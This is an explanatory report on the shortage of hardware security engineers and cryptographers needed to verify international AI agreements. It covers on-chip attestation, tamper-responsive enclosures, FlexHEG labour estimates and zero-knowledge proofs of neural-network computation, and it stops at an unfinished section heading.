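# The Shortage of Hardware Security Engineers and Applied Cryptographers for AI Verification

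## What is AI verification, and which specialists does it need?

AI verification means checking that another party's claims about its AI development or use are true, without learning its secrets. The party that makes the claim is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. Either can be a company, a government or an international body. The claim might be that a training run stayed under an agreed size, or that the model a company offers its customers is the one that passed a safety test. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds others, including claims about where the computing takes place and what data went into training.

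Much of the interest in AI verification comes from the prospect of agreements between rival states, above all the United States and China. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare the states' situation to a prisoner's dilemma: both sides might prefer mutual restraint, but neither will hold back while the other could cheat undetected. Any such agreement needs rules and an institution to enforce them, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds a third component, the technical mechanisms that establish whether the parties comply. This report is about the specialists who build those mechanisms.

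An inspector with full access to a laboratory could settle many of the questions by reading the training code and logs, but she would also learn secrets valuable to competitors. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a human inspector cannot be made to forget, whereas both sides can read a piece of code in advance and check that it releases only the agreed result. The verifier needs secrecy too, because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain such knowledge, and a prover who sees the questions beforehand can train a model to pass them.

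Confidential computing, a hardware feature of recent AI chips, is a partial answer that is already on sale. It lets agreed code run on private data and release only the result. It relies on attestation, a device's signed statement of what hardware and software it is running. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have used confidential computing in a demonstration. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined effort by a great power.

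Experts disagree about how far off better verification is. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considered hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or beside an AI chip that report on or restrict how the chip is used. Expert views on making these work between states ranged from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to totally impossible.

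### Six layers, three of them technical

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown of the work, based on the literature and 18 expert interviews. It sorts the options into six "layers". Each layer is a set of methods that could in principle check compliance from end to end, so a second layer backs up the first. The layers are meant to verify large-scale activity, in which thousands of high-end chips run for months.

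The first layer is inside the AI chips. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software, and that software could log what the chip ran and sign the log. This layer gives the clearest view of the computation. But most computer security relies on trusting at least one of the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user, and here all four may be working for the same government.

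The second layer does the checking outside the chip, using network taps that copy the data passing between AI chips so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work. A related proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor and the AI chip together in a tamper-resistant enclosure, which makes physical interference hard, detectable or self-defeating. The third layer combines analog sensors, mainly power meters, with recomputation, which means re-running a sample of the declared work on trusted machines to see whether the results match.

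The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the ordinary activities of national intelligence agencies. These need lawyers, interviewers and case officers rather than chip designers or cryptographers, although agencies that break into foreign networks also employ security specialists. Whistleblowers need a secure way to communicate, and common tools such as Tor do not protect an employee whose screen is under surveillance. Baker and colleagues suggest a low-tech solution, in which the prover regularly sends all relevant staff to an office the verifier controls, so that a whistleblower would not stand out.

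The supply of specialists would hardly matter if the three personnel layers were reliable, but they depend on someone revealing what they know. Many people on a large project could do so. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a state could give a forbidden project to a small, loyal and closely watched team, which could shrink further as AI systems take over engineering work. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three personnel layers as unclear. These are the layers to start with, but a government relying on an agreement for its security would probably also want at least one technical layer.

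### Which occupation does each research challenge need?

Four occupations cover most of the technical work. A chip security designer builds the protected parts of a chip and the defences around them. A firmware engineer writes the low-level software that starts and controls a chip or device. A cryptographer designs the signatures, commitments and proofs that let one party rely on data from another. A machine-learning systems engineer makes neural networks run efficiently across many chips, and so knows what memory traffic and power draw look like during training.

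In the chip industry, a "verification engineer" checks a design for faults before the factory makes it. Despite the title, the job has nothing to do with treaties. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) describes the security side of the job as deciding what needs protection, modelling the threats, planning tests, building simulations and formal checks, and reasoning about countermeasures. This work is labour-intensive, and its skills overlap with those of AI verification.

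Baker and colleagues list eleven open challenges for the three technical layers and sort them into hardware, computer science and machine learning, and organisational problems. They do not match the challenges to occupations, so the assignments below are inferences from what each task involves.

| Layer | Challenge | Leading occupation | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip | Confirm which code, model and data a chip is using, even if the prover disguises them | Firmware engineer | Machine-learning systems engineer |
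| On-chip | Check that a scanned chip matches its published design | Chip security designer | Microscopy and chip reverse-engineering staff |
| On-chip | Produce open, heavily vetted designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing | Chip security designer | Firmware engineer, cryptographer |
| On-chip | Get those designs into leading AI chips | Chip security designer at the chipmaker | Executives willing to accept the cost |
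| Network taps | Show from copied traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work | Machine-learning systems engineer | Firmware engineer |
| Network taps | Design and make the taps | Network hardware engineer | Chip security designer, firmware engineer |
| Network taps | Build small clusters that both sides can guard | Data-centre engineer | Physical security staff |
| Analog sensors | Detect code and data built to fool recomputation | Machine-learning systems engineer | Computer security researcher |
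| Analog sensors | Predict how fast a workload should run and how much power it should draw | Machine-learning systems engineer | Electronics engineer |
| Analog sensors | Design and make the sensors | Electronics engineer | Firmware engineer |
| Analog sensors | Make tamper-proof server enclosures | Chip security designer | Mechanical engineer |

On this reading, chip security designers lead four of the eleven problems and machine-learning systems engineers lead three. Firmware engineers lead only one but support four more, partly because almost any device that signs its own readings has firmware that someone must write and defend. Baker and colleagues note that the machine-learning problems often require expertise in low-level implementation, which rules out many people whose experience is in building models with standard tools. Once the prototypes exist, hardware security specialists are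 needed again to attack them, which is known as red teaming.

Cryptographers lead none of the work in the table, although zero-knowledge proofs have been put forward as the natural answer to verification. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, it could show that a given model produced a given output while keeping the model secret. Baker and colleagues left such proofs out of their layers because they roughly estimated in early 2025 that a proof took about 500,000 times as much computing as the work it proved, and because the systems they reviewed exposed the model's architecture. A scheme built on hardware needs a few cryptographers, mostly to apply established methods for signatures and keys, while a scheme built on proofs would need many more to work on unsolved problems.

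### One claim, worked through

Training creates or changes a model, and inference runs a finished one to get answers. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) gives as its first example of a useful claim: "This compute is only being used for inference and not training." Amodo is a hardware engineering firm building a pilot verification system.

Verification would be easier with chips that could run models but were very poor at training them, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) found that not all inference chips now on the market are limited enough for that. With ordinary AI chips and off-chip devices, the verifier's tasks are roughly as follows.

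1. Establish which chips the claim covers, and that no extra cables or machines connect to them. Inspectors and data-centre technicians can do this.
2. Fit power meters and network taps, and make their readings trustworthy. An electronics engineer and a network hardware engineer build the devices, a firmware engineer makes them sign what they record, and a chip security designer protects the keys and the casing.
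3. Have the prover commit to its records. The prover hands over a short cryptographic fingerprint of each log and cannot quietly change the log later. A cryptographer should review the scheme, though the method is standard.
4. Re-run a random sample of the declared prompts on trusted machines. This falls to machine-learning systems engineers, since the same model can give slightly different results when chips add rounded numbers in a different order.
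5. Check that the declared inference accounts for all the time the chips were busy. This is work for the same engineers.
6. Pay hardware security researchers to cheat the system, and repair what they break.

The fifth task shows why a general knowledge of AI is not enough. In one version of the method that Baker and colleagues set out,

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

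where utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that useful work achieves. Suppose that 1,000 chips run nothing but inference for a day, which makes 24,000 chip-hours, and that they reach 30 per cent of peak. If the verifier assumes that an efficient operator would have reached 40 per cent, the declared work accounts for only 18,000 chip-hours. A quarter of the day now looks like hidden training, although the prover is honest. If the verifier errs in the other direction, a dishonest prover can hide real training in the gap. Utilisation in practice varies from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the workload, the hardware and the programming, so the estimate has to come from somebody who has tuned such systems.

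A cruder test would skip tasks 3 to 5 and check only whether the power draw resembles training or inference. It would need fewer people, but it would not show what the inference is for. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have generated, so a cluster running only inference could pass the test while producing training data for another cluster.

Zero-knowledge proofs would not remove the need for hardware specialists. A proof can show that a declared answer came from a declared model, but the verifier must also confirm that the chips ran only declared work, and even many valid proofs do not show that. The verifier still needs a trustworthy measure of the chips' activity from meters, taps or on-chip logs. Moving verification entirely on-chip would not save labour, because although fewer people would model power draw, more would design secure boot and firmware, probably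 inside the chipmaker.

The 2026 pilots divide the work much as the list does. Amodo has workstreams on tap design, power analysis, memory wipes and network traffic fingerprinting, and is testing recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded red team attacks verification equipment on racks of older H100 chips and publishes the results.

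### Too few people, or too little money?

Economists define a labour shortage narrowly, as a situation in which employers want to hire more workers of some kind at the going pay than are available. In the textbook case, pay then rises until the gap closes, as more people enter the field and some employers decide to hire fewer. Shortages last when pay rises slowly or new workers take years to train.

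By this definition, an employer who cannot afford the going pay does not face a shortage. If a nonprofit offers half of what a chipmaker pays and nobody applies, there may be plenty of qualified people, all working for chipmakers. If a laboratory matches the chipmaker's offer and the post is still empty a year later, there are too few qualified people. Raising salaries solves the nonprofit's problem fairly quickly, but in a shortage it mostly moves the same few people between employers until more are trained.

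There may also be very few jobs to fill. Baker and colleagues found that most of their challenges had received little or no work as of early 2025. Their explanation is that industry and academia don't normally study a scenario in which everyone from chip designer to user may collude; they don't attribute the lack of work to failed recruitment. They count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2–10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms after a 2025 announcement. Assuming each specialist costs $400,000 a year in total, the 2024 grants would pay for about ten people for one year. With so few jobs available, neglected research problems are weak evidence for or against a shortage in the economist's sense.

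## What must hardware security engineers build, and why is the skill rare?

A chip's reports on its own work are useful to a verifier only if the prover, who owns the chip, cannot change the code that writes them. Hardware security engineers start from the root of trust, a small, protected part of the chip that holds the keys and code on which all later security checks depend. In theory, nobody can alter that part after manufacture, and all other software starts only after something already trusted has checked it. Phones, laptops and servers have worked this way for years.

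### From a secret key to a signed report

The chain begins with a secret number that each chip acquires during manufacture. The chip either stores this number or derives it from tiny physical differences between chips (a technique known as a physically unclonable function). It uses the secret to compute a private key, which never leaves the chip, and a public key, which the maker records. Anything signed with the private key must have come from that chip, unless somebody has extracted the key. This work requires a chip designer who understands cryptography as a physical process, because a circuit whose arithmetic is correct can still reveal a key through its timing or power use. The maker also has to run a production line on which no employee can copy the secrets.

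In secure boot, the chip starts at power-on by running a short program that the maker has built permanently into it. The program computes a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, of the firmware and checks the maker's signature on it. If the signature is valid, the firmware starts and checks the next piece of software in the same way. The firmware engineer who writes the permanent program cannot correct a mistake in it once the chip has left the factory. Some teams therefore use formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, report that the security logic on the small control processors inside Nvidia's AI chips appears to have such proofs. The engineer must also allow for attackers who physically disturb the chip. A common defence is to repeat the important steps and compare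 the results.

Firmware needs updates, if only to fix faults, and every new version needs a valid signature. The chip must also refuse old versions, or an attacker could reinstall one with a known fault. Rollback protection does this by keeping a minimum version number in secure memory. The work combines firmware engineering with key management, since anyone who steals the signing key can install any code on every device that trusts that key.

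For attestation, the root of trust stores a hash of each piece of software as it loads. When the verifier asks, the chip signs these hashes together with a fresh random number from the verifier, so the prover cannot replay an old answer. A cryptographer designs the exchange and a firmware engineer implements it. The company EQTY Lab has extended the idea to training. Its system uses hardware keys in the server's processor and AI chip to sign a record of the software first loaded, and another key to sign the code and data that follow.

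The verifier then has to check the signature and the hashes. She needs a reliable list of the public keys of genuine chips and a list of the hashes that belong to approved software. For the second list, somebody must have reviewed the source code and compiled it to exactly the same bits. Security engineers with an ordinary software background can do most of this. Attestation makes records hard to falsify, but no amount of skill will make it stop the owner from running other software without producing any records.

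Chipmakers can build on an existing design. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes an open-source block that goes inside data-centre processors, including AI chips, and gives them an identity, a record of what they loaded at start-up, and attestation. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project. However, standard parts do not guarantee security. Researchers have found serious weaknesses in several commercial products, including the isolation features of server processors and an older IBM security module.

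### Keeping attackers away from the chip

A prover that owns the building can attack a chip with laboratory equipment for as long as it likes. Engineers counter this by building an enclosure around the chip, the server or the whole rack. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has interfered with it. A tamper-responsive one detects the interference as it happens and erases its keys or disables the chip. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough where inspectors can visit and nobody needs to stop the misuse immediately. But if a state has promised that its chips will be unable to break a rule, the enclosure has to be tamper-responsive, because the state could otherwise cut it open without hiding the damage and then break the rule.

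The usual sensor is a mesh, a fine conductor that winds back and forth through the enclosure wall. A circuit continually measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance, and a cut or a drilled hole changes the reading. Other sensors detect radiation, laser light and unusual temperatures. All of these sensors need a battery, because otherwise an attacker could disable them by disconnecting the power. Engineers can instead derive the secret key from the mesh's electrical properties, so that damaging the wall destroys the key. This needs no battery, but computing the key can take seconds, while battery-powered sensors can respond in about a thousandth of a second.

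Erasing the keys protects secrets and stops the chip from signing further attestations, but it may not stop someone from using the chip's computing power. To prevent that, the enclosure has to damage the chip, for example by discharging a capacitor into its circuits. The designers then have to worry about false alarms, since a faulty sensor could destroy working hardware worth tens of thousands of dollars.

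Seals and cameras are cheaper, and nuclear inspectors have long used both. Data centres usually have cameras already. Petrie and Aarne accept that older seals are imperfect but think it would be hard to defeat them on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

The main benchmark for tamper-responsive devices is FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. Level 4, the highest of its four levels, requires the strongest physical protection. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four level 4 devices on sale, all from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. That cost matters because large-scale training needs thousands of chips. An attack that takes an expert team a month per enclosure would be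 a disaster for a bank with one master key, but it would hardly help a government that wanted 10,000 chips for a secret training run.

Heat makes AI servers harder to protect than most security devices. A single Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts. If the protective layer lies between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If it surrounds both, the heat has to pass through it. Air could carry the heat out through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, with a radio sensor to detect changes in the foam's shape. In a liquid-cooled server, a closed loop inside the enclosure could transfer its heat to a second loop at the boundary.

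Repairs are a further problem, because it is safest never to reopen the enclosure. If each chip has a 5 per cent chance of needing repair in a given year and failures are independent, an enclosure with eight chips has a 34 per cent chance of needing repair that year. For one with 72 chips, the number in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, the chance is over 97 per cent. The operator could install spare chips and leave the broken ones in place. This is easier when all the chips connect through central switches than in a grid like Google's, where one broken chip disrupts the routes between others. Small enclosures need repair less often, but they take longer to design because they have to fit closely around each model of chip.

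An enclosure team therefore needs security engineers as well as people who understand cooling and know what technicians do when a rack fails. Few people have had reason to learn all of this along with tamper sensor design.

### What changes when the maker may be on the other side

A bank that buys a security module worries about thieves and dishonest employees. It trusts the module's maker, which has a commercial reason to help. Under a treaty between the United States and China, one side would have to rely on devices from the other side's companies, which may be part of the collusion that Baker and colleagues warn about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that most security work doesn't have to consider hardware backdoors, but under such a treaty each party needs confidence that nobody in the supply chain, from Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC to the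 memory maker Micron, has planted one.

Both the device's owner and the governing authority must be able to trust it. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the requirements for such devices, Dalrymple (2025) says the owner must be sure that the device will never leak or alter the owner's data, whatever updates arrive later. The authority must be sure that forbidden computations will not run, even if a foreign government is secretly helping the owner. Dalrymple also wants the device to work with no outgoing connection, so that the owner need not worry about what it might transmit. He considers it settled that engineers can write software without exploitable faults, given enough effort, but is less certain that they can secure hardware against physical attack.

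These demands conflict with common practice among makers of tamper-resistant products, who rely partly on secrecy. Little public information exists, for example, about how the level 4 devices from IBM and Private Machines work. A rival state cannot accept a device whose contents it is not allowed to examine, so the design has to be open and remain secure even when an attacker has read all of it. An engineer with twenty years in closed products may never have had to meet that requirement.

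Publishing the design is not enough, because the factory might have made something else. Inspectors can pick chips at random and compare scans of them with the published design. If one chip in a hundred contained a hidden change, they would have to scan about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), assuming a scan always reveals the change. Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to make the comparison less critical. One is to run the checking code on a reprogrammable chip with a very regular layout, where alterations should be easier to see. The other is to buy processors from three different manufacturers, give them the same instructions and accept the majority result, although each additional supplier could also try to sabotage the system.

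Updates need joint control as well. A commercial device accepts firmware signed by its maker, but a treaty device might require signatures from three of five governments. The device would compute the hash of the new firmware, discard signatures from anyone not on its list, and install the update once three different parties had validly signed. If the code only counted valid signatures, one government could approve an update alone by signing it three times. The parties also face a political choice about whether to put some rules beyond the reach of future votes. To do so, they would have to make part of the code permanent, and then nobody could repair a security fault found in it without the users' cooperation.

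*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of hardware security, machine-learning and policy researchers. The problems it lists as still needing research include defending against well-resourced attackers (potentially including states), protecting the privacy of chip owners, and making mechanisms work across different chips and networks.

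### How would FlexHEG work?

Petrie and Aarne's report for ARIA, a British government research funding agency, is the most detailed public account of how to build a FlexHEG. The secure processor inside the enclosure, which they call the "guarantee processor", observes the AI chip and signs a certificate if the chip's work follows the agreed rules. The certificate need not reveal anything else about the model.

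The guarantee processor needs reliable access to the chip's data. Petrie and Aarne recommend putting the processor in the network interface controller, the component that connects an AI chip to the rest of the cluster. Data moving between servers has to pass through this controller, so the processor can inspect, encrypt or block it. This placement, which they call an interlock, lets engineers treat the AI chip as a black box, so they need less information from Nvidia. Data-centre operators can also replace network controllers, as Amazon already does, but they may be reluctant to because large cloud companies have built their own systems around the existing parts.

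One rule might limit the number of operations used to produce a model. If each chip simply kept a running total and sent it along with its results, some work would be counted more than once. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A now receives a total of 3,000, adds its own 2,000 and arrives at 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000. In the FlexHEG scheme, each interlock keeps a separate count for every chip. When data arrives, the interlock compares the incoming counts with its own and keeps the higher number for each chip. A million counts take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

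A dishonest developer could still bring in the results of an earlier run disguised as training data. The system therefore has to record a hash of all outside data, and either an auditor vouches for the data or the interlock imposes a delay. The two researchers roughly estimate that encrypting everything an Nvidia H100 sends over its fast links to neighbouring chips would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing capacity, so they would prefer to use special circuits for it.

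Petrie and Aarne divide the development into four projects and estimate the labour that each needs.

| Project | Main skills | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Hardware engineering, hardware security, data-centre operations | 2–10 |
| Trustworthy guarantee processor | Chip design, chip analysis | 2–4 to study existing parts, 10–40 for a new design |
| Accurate record of the computation | Applied mathematics, firmware engineering | About 24 |
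| Automatic checking of the rules | Computer science, mathematics | 4 for basic rules, 10 or more for harder ones |

The estimates total 42 person-years at the low end, with basic rules only, and 92 or more at the high end. The enclosure and the processor take 14 to 54 of these, so a three-year project would employ 5 to 18 people on them at a time. At the $400,000 per specialist assumed earlier, all the work would cost about $17–37 million, within the $10–100 million that Petrie and Aarne give for the effort. Combining the four results and paying people to attack the finished system would add to the labour.

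The low figures are probably optimistic. The proposed guarantee processor could build on OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust that Google and its partners have developed. OpenTitan has taken hundreds of contributors more than seven years. The comparison is loose, because OpenTitan is a complete chip and many of its contributors may have done very little. But the guarantee processor would need capabilities that an ordinary root of trust lacks, including enough speed to re-check about 1/192 of the work of an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

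### Slow chips and slow learning

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists FlexHEG among the mechanisms that must be started well before they are needed. It estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take 1 to 3 years. New AI chips with stronger security would take 2 to 5 years, including the time until they make up most of the world's stock. Retrofits are faster because the added processor can be much simpler than an AI chip and does not have to wait for the next generation of chips.

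Petrie and Aarne are more pessimistic about new chips. They estimate that it will take 1 to 4 years to get the changes into all the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to displace the old in frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the chipmaker starts. The wait will be longer if growth in computing power slows, because old chips will stay useful for longer. Petrie and Aarne expect a third-party version to be deployed in 2 to 4 years if it fits easily into existing servers.

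Engineers learn slowly for the same reason. A web developer can release a change and see the same day whether it works. According to OpenTitan, Google and its partners launched the project in 2018, froze the first chip's design in June 2023, had validated chips in February 2024, began production a year later and saw the first product ship in March 2026. An engineer who made a mistake just before the design freeze could have found it in laboratory tests the following year, but would have waited nearly three years for a customer to report it. If a major chip takes about three years from the start of design to release, as some reports suggest for Nvidia, an engineer sees only about three complete cycles in a decade.

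Engineers find many mistakes before manufacture. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports more than 40,000 tests running on the design every night. Simulation works well for learning digital logic but less well for learning tamper resistance, which depends on how a finished device behaves when someone heats it, drills it or puts it under a microscope. Engineers can only learn that from real devices, so it is hard to train them quickly. If governments waited until a treaty was close before recruiting beginners, those beginners might have finished only one chip by the time they were needed.

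### Who builds the open roots of trust?

OpenTitan and Caliptra are the closest existing projects to a processor that rival states could both inspect, and their records show roughly how many people do such work in public. Google reported more than 275 contributors to OpenTitan's code in March 2026, and the project's website now gives a figure of more than 300. lowRISC, the nonprofit that maintains OpenTitan, claims more than 630 in *Project Stewardship*. It probably counts more of the project's repositories, since its figure for individual changes is also about twice as high.

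The figures for Caliptra differ even more. The Linux Foundation's *CHIPS Alliance Fund* page lists 571 contributors from 39 organisations, but it counts activities as slight as reporting a problem. A 2024 snapshot from Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, shows that only ten people had proposed changes to Caliptra's hardware code, while 26 had reported problems (*GitHub / chipsalliance / caliptra-rtl issue stats*). For one firmware component, a 2025 Ecosyste.ms snapshot shows twelve people proposing changes, three of whom made 119 of the 142 proposals. These snapshots may be incomplete, and engineers at the member companies may do much of their work elsewhere. Still, the number of people who could lead the design of an open root of trust is probably closer to the dozens than to the hundreds in the headline counts.

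These statistics don't cover the contributors' degrees or years of experience, but the organisations behind the projects suggest where the leading engineers learned their trade. Google's *OpenTitan at one year* (2020) lists the project's partners as the security company Giesecke and Devrient, the storage firms Western Digital and Seagate, the chipmaker Nuvoton and the university ETH Zürich. According to lowRISC's *Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable* (2026), a few partners supplied both money and engineers. Caliptra's technical committee consists of its four founding companies. A degree in electronic engineering or computer science can teach digital design, low-level programming and some cryptography, but people mostly learn how to take a secure chip through manufacture and certification by working at a company that makes one.

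Attacking a finished chip is a separate skill, and OpenTitan brought in testers from outside its founding group to do it. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, joined the project to test the chip against physical and logical attacks, according to its announcement, *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. A treaty would need laboratories like this on both sides, since neither government would accept the other's test results.

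Open projects may also spread the skill more widely than closed ones. Google says one benefit of OpenTitan is that expertise stays with the project when people change employers. An engineer who spends ten years on a secret design for a commercial vendor or a government agency cannot publish it or teach from it, so the next person has to work out much of it again.

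## What must cryptographers do to prove a neural network's computation?

Using zero-knowledge proofs to show that someone ran or trained a neural network as claimed is called zkML. Every hardware method requires the verifier to trust some device, whether a chip, an enclosure or a network tap, but zkML does not. The prover can run the model on any chip, and if the proof system is sound, a false claim has almost no chance of passing.

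Proofs work on exact equations between whole numbers, while AI chips do fast, approximate arithmetic on fractions. Cryptographers must therefore rewrite the network in a form a proof can handle, without changing its answers much or leaving the prover room to cheat.

### Turning the network into equations

The rewriting begins with quantization, which replaces fractions with whole numbers. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is to multiply each number by 2ˢ and round down. With s = 8, a weight of 0.7316 becomes 187, since 0.7316 × 256 is about 187.3.

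Multiplying two such numbers also multiplies their scales, so the network has to divide the product by 256 again and round it. Suppose it multiplies 187 by 300. The product is 56,100, and dividing by 256 gives 219 with a remainder of 36. The prover has to show that

56,100 = 256 × 219 + 36

and also that the remainder lies between 0 and 255. If the cryptographer forgets the second condition, the prover can claim that the answer is 200, because 56,100 = 256 × 200 + 4,900 is also true. A large model needs billions of these checks, and any step without one lets a dishonest prover choose the result.

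An ordinary language model's computation is not exact enough to prove, because its results can vary slightly from run to run. This variation also complicates recomputation, and one changed token (a word or part of a word) alters everything after it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore defines a whole-number version of a language model in which the inputs determine every rounding and every choice of token. The provider then has to serve that version to its customers.

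The equations hold over a finite field, which is the set of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with results that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Together, the additions and multiplications form an arithmetic circuit. Older systems use primes of about 256 bits, so no value in the network comes near p, but each multiplication takes a chip many operations. Solberg uses p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, about 2.1 billion, which fits in a single machine word. However, the values in a large model can come close to this p. For example, a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹. Two numbers that differ by p are equal in the field, so Solberg had to show that neither side of any equation can grow large enough for this to happen.

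### Checking a matrix product with sumcheck

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets the verifier check such a sum without adding it up.

Take a small case. The prover multiplies the lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8) entry by entry and claims that the products add up to 70. Now blend the two halves of each list using a number x. The first list becomes (1 − x) × (1, 2) + x × (3, 4), which is (1 + 2x, 2 + 2x), and the second becomes (5 + 2x, 6 + 2x). The sum of the products is then

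g(x) = (1 + 2x)(5 + 2x) + (2 + 2x)(6 + 2x) = 17 + 28x + 8x²

At x = 0 this gives 17, the first half of the original sum, and at x = 1 it gives 53, the second half. The prover sends g. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 and picks a random x, say 3. The prover must now prove that the blended lists (7, 8) and (11, 12) give g(3) = 173, a sum with half as many terms as the original. Another round reduces each list to a single number, and the verifier checks their product.

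A prover who had claimed 71 would have to send a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so if the verifier picks x at random from a field F with |F| elements, the prover gets away with the lie in that round with probability at most 2/|F|. Otherwise the prover is left with another false claim about a shorter list.

Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes 4,096³, or about 6.9 × 10¹⁰, multiplications. To check the product without repeating that work, the verifier picks 12 random numbers to combine the rows of the first matrix into one row, and 12 more to combine the columns of the second into one column. Combining the rows and columns of the claimed product with the same random numbers gives a single number, which should equal the row times the column. The row times the column is a sum of 4,096 terms, and since 4,096 = 2¹², sumcheck takes 12 rounds.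 In each round the prover sends three field elements, enough to determine a quadratic, for a total of 36.

The soundness error is the greatest chance that a false claim will pass. For the 12 rounds, it is at most 12 × 2/|F| = 24/|F|. Blending adds at most another 24/|F|, because a wrong product might happen to blend to the right number, so the total is at most 48/|F|. If the verifier drew her random numbers from Solberg's field of 2.1 billion elements, the bound would be about 1 in 44 million, which is far too weak against a prover who can keep trying on a fast computer. Solberg instead draws them from a larger field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, built on top of the small one. The bound then falls below 1 in 10³⁵, and the prover's 36 elements take 576 bytes.

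This is not yet a usable proof. At the end the verifier needs one blended number from each matrix, and to compute these herself she would have to read about 34 million entries, including the prover's secret weights. The 36 field elements also reveal something about the matrices. The prover still has to compute the product, then do roughly 50 million more multiplications for the blending. These are less than 0.1 per cent of the number needed for the product itself, so proving it adds fairly little computation, even though field multiplications are slower on an AI chip than its usual arithmetic.

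### Lookup tables for the other steps

Between matrix products, a network applies functions, such as exponentials, that are awkward to build from additions and multiplications. The cryptographer lists every valid pair of input and output in a table, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. The prover can also use a table of the numbers 0 to 255 to show that the remainder in the rounding example is in that range.

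A common method, LogUp, uses random weights to turn each pair into a single number and then checks at a random point X that

Σ 1/(X − aᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(X − tⱼ)

where the aᵢ are the entries the prover used, the tⱼ are the rows of the table, and mⱼ is the number of times the prover used row j. An entry that is missing from the table leaves a fraction on the left that nothing on the right can match.

An exception arises because p copies of the same fraction add up to zero in the field, so a false entry would vanish if the prover used it exactly p times. This could never happen with a 256-bit prime, but it could with Solberg's, because a proof for 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 108 billion lookups, some 50 times p. Sable therefore splits the lookups into 103 batches, each smaller than p.

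Lookups can take much more time than matrix products. In *Certified but Private* (2026), proving took 107 seconds for a small image-recognition network with layers of 1,024 units, of which lookups took 66, commitments 16 and matrix products 9. Those proofs concern a guarantee about the network's behaviour, so the shares would be different for a chatbot's answer. Xia, Xu and Wang measured six provers in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) and found that the main bottleneck depends on the proof system and the length of the input.

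### Commitments, challenges and secrecy

Before the proof begins, the prover commits to its weights, just as it would to its logs. The commitment also supplies the blended numbers that the verifier needs at the end of sumcheck. In one approach, the prover expands the weights with an error-correcting code, so that changing even one weight changes at least half of the encoded numbers. It then combines the encoded numbers into one fingerprint with a tree of hashes, and the verifier asks to see a random sample of the encoded numbers. Sable's verifier makes 153 such queries. Other systems, including zkLLM, compute the fingerprint with elliptic curves, which keeps proofs short but makes the arithmetic slow.

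So far the verifier has had to be present, because the prover must not know her random numbers in advance. The Fiat–Shamir method replaces each random number with a hash of everything the prover has sent up to that point, so anyone can check the finished proof at any time. But if the designer leaves a message out of the hash, the prover may be able to change that message after seeing the next number. Solberg left some final messages out to save work, which is safe only because no random number comes after them.

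A prover working alone can also try as often as it likes, so the complete system's soundness error must be tiny. Sable's is 2⁻¹⁰³, or about 1 in 10³¹, which includes credit for the extra computation the system requires for each attempt.

The designer makes the proof zero-knowledge by adding random masks to the committed data and to the prover's messages. Solberg has not built this part yet. Without it, about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so for now Sable is a tool for auditing models with public weights.

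### How expensive is a proof of inference?

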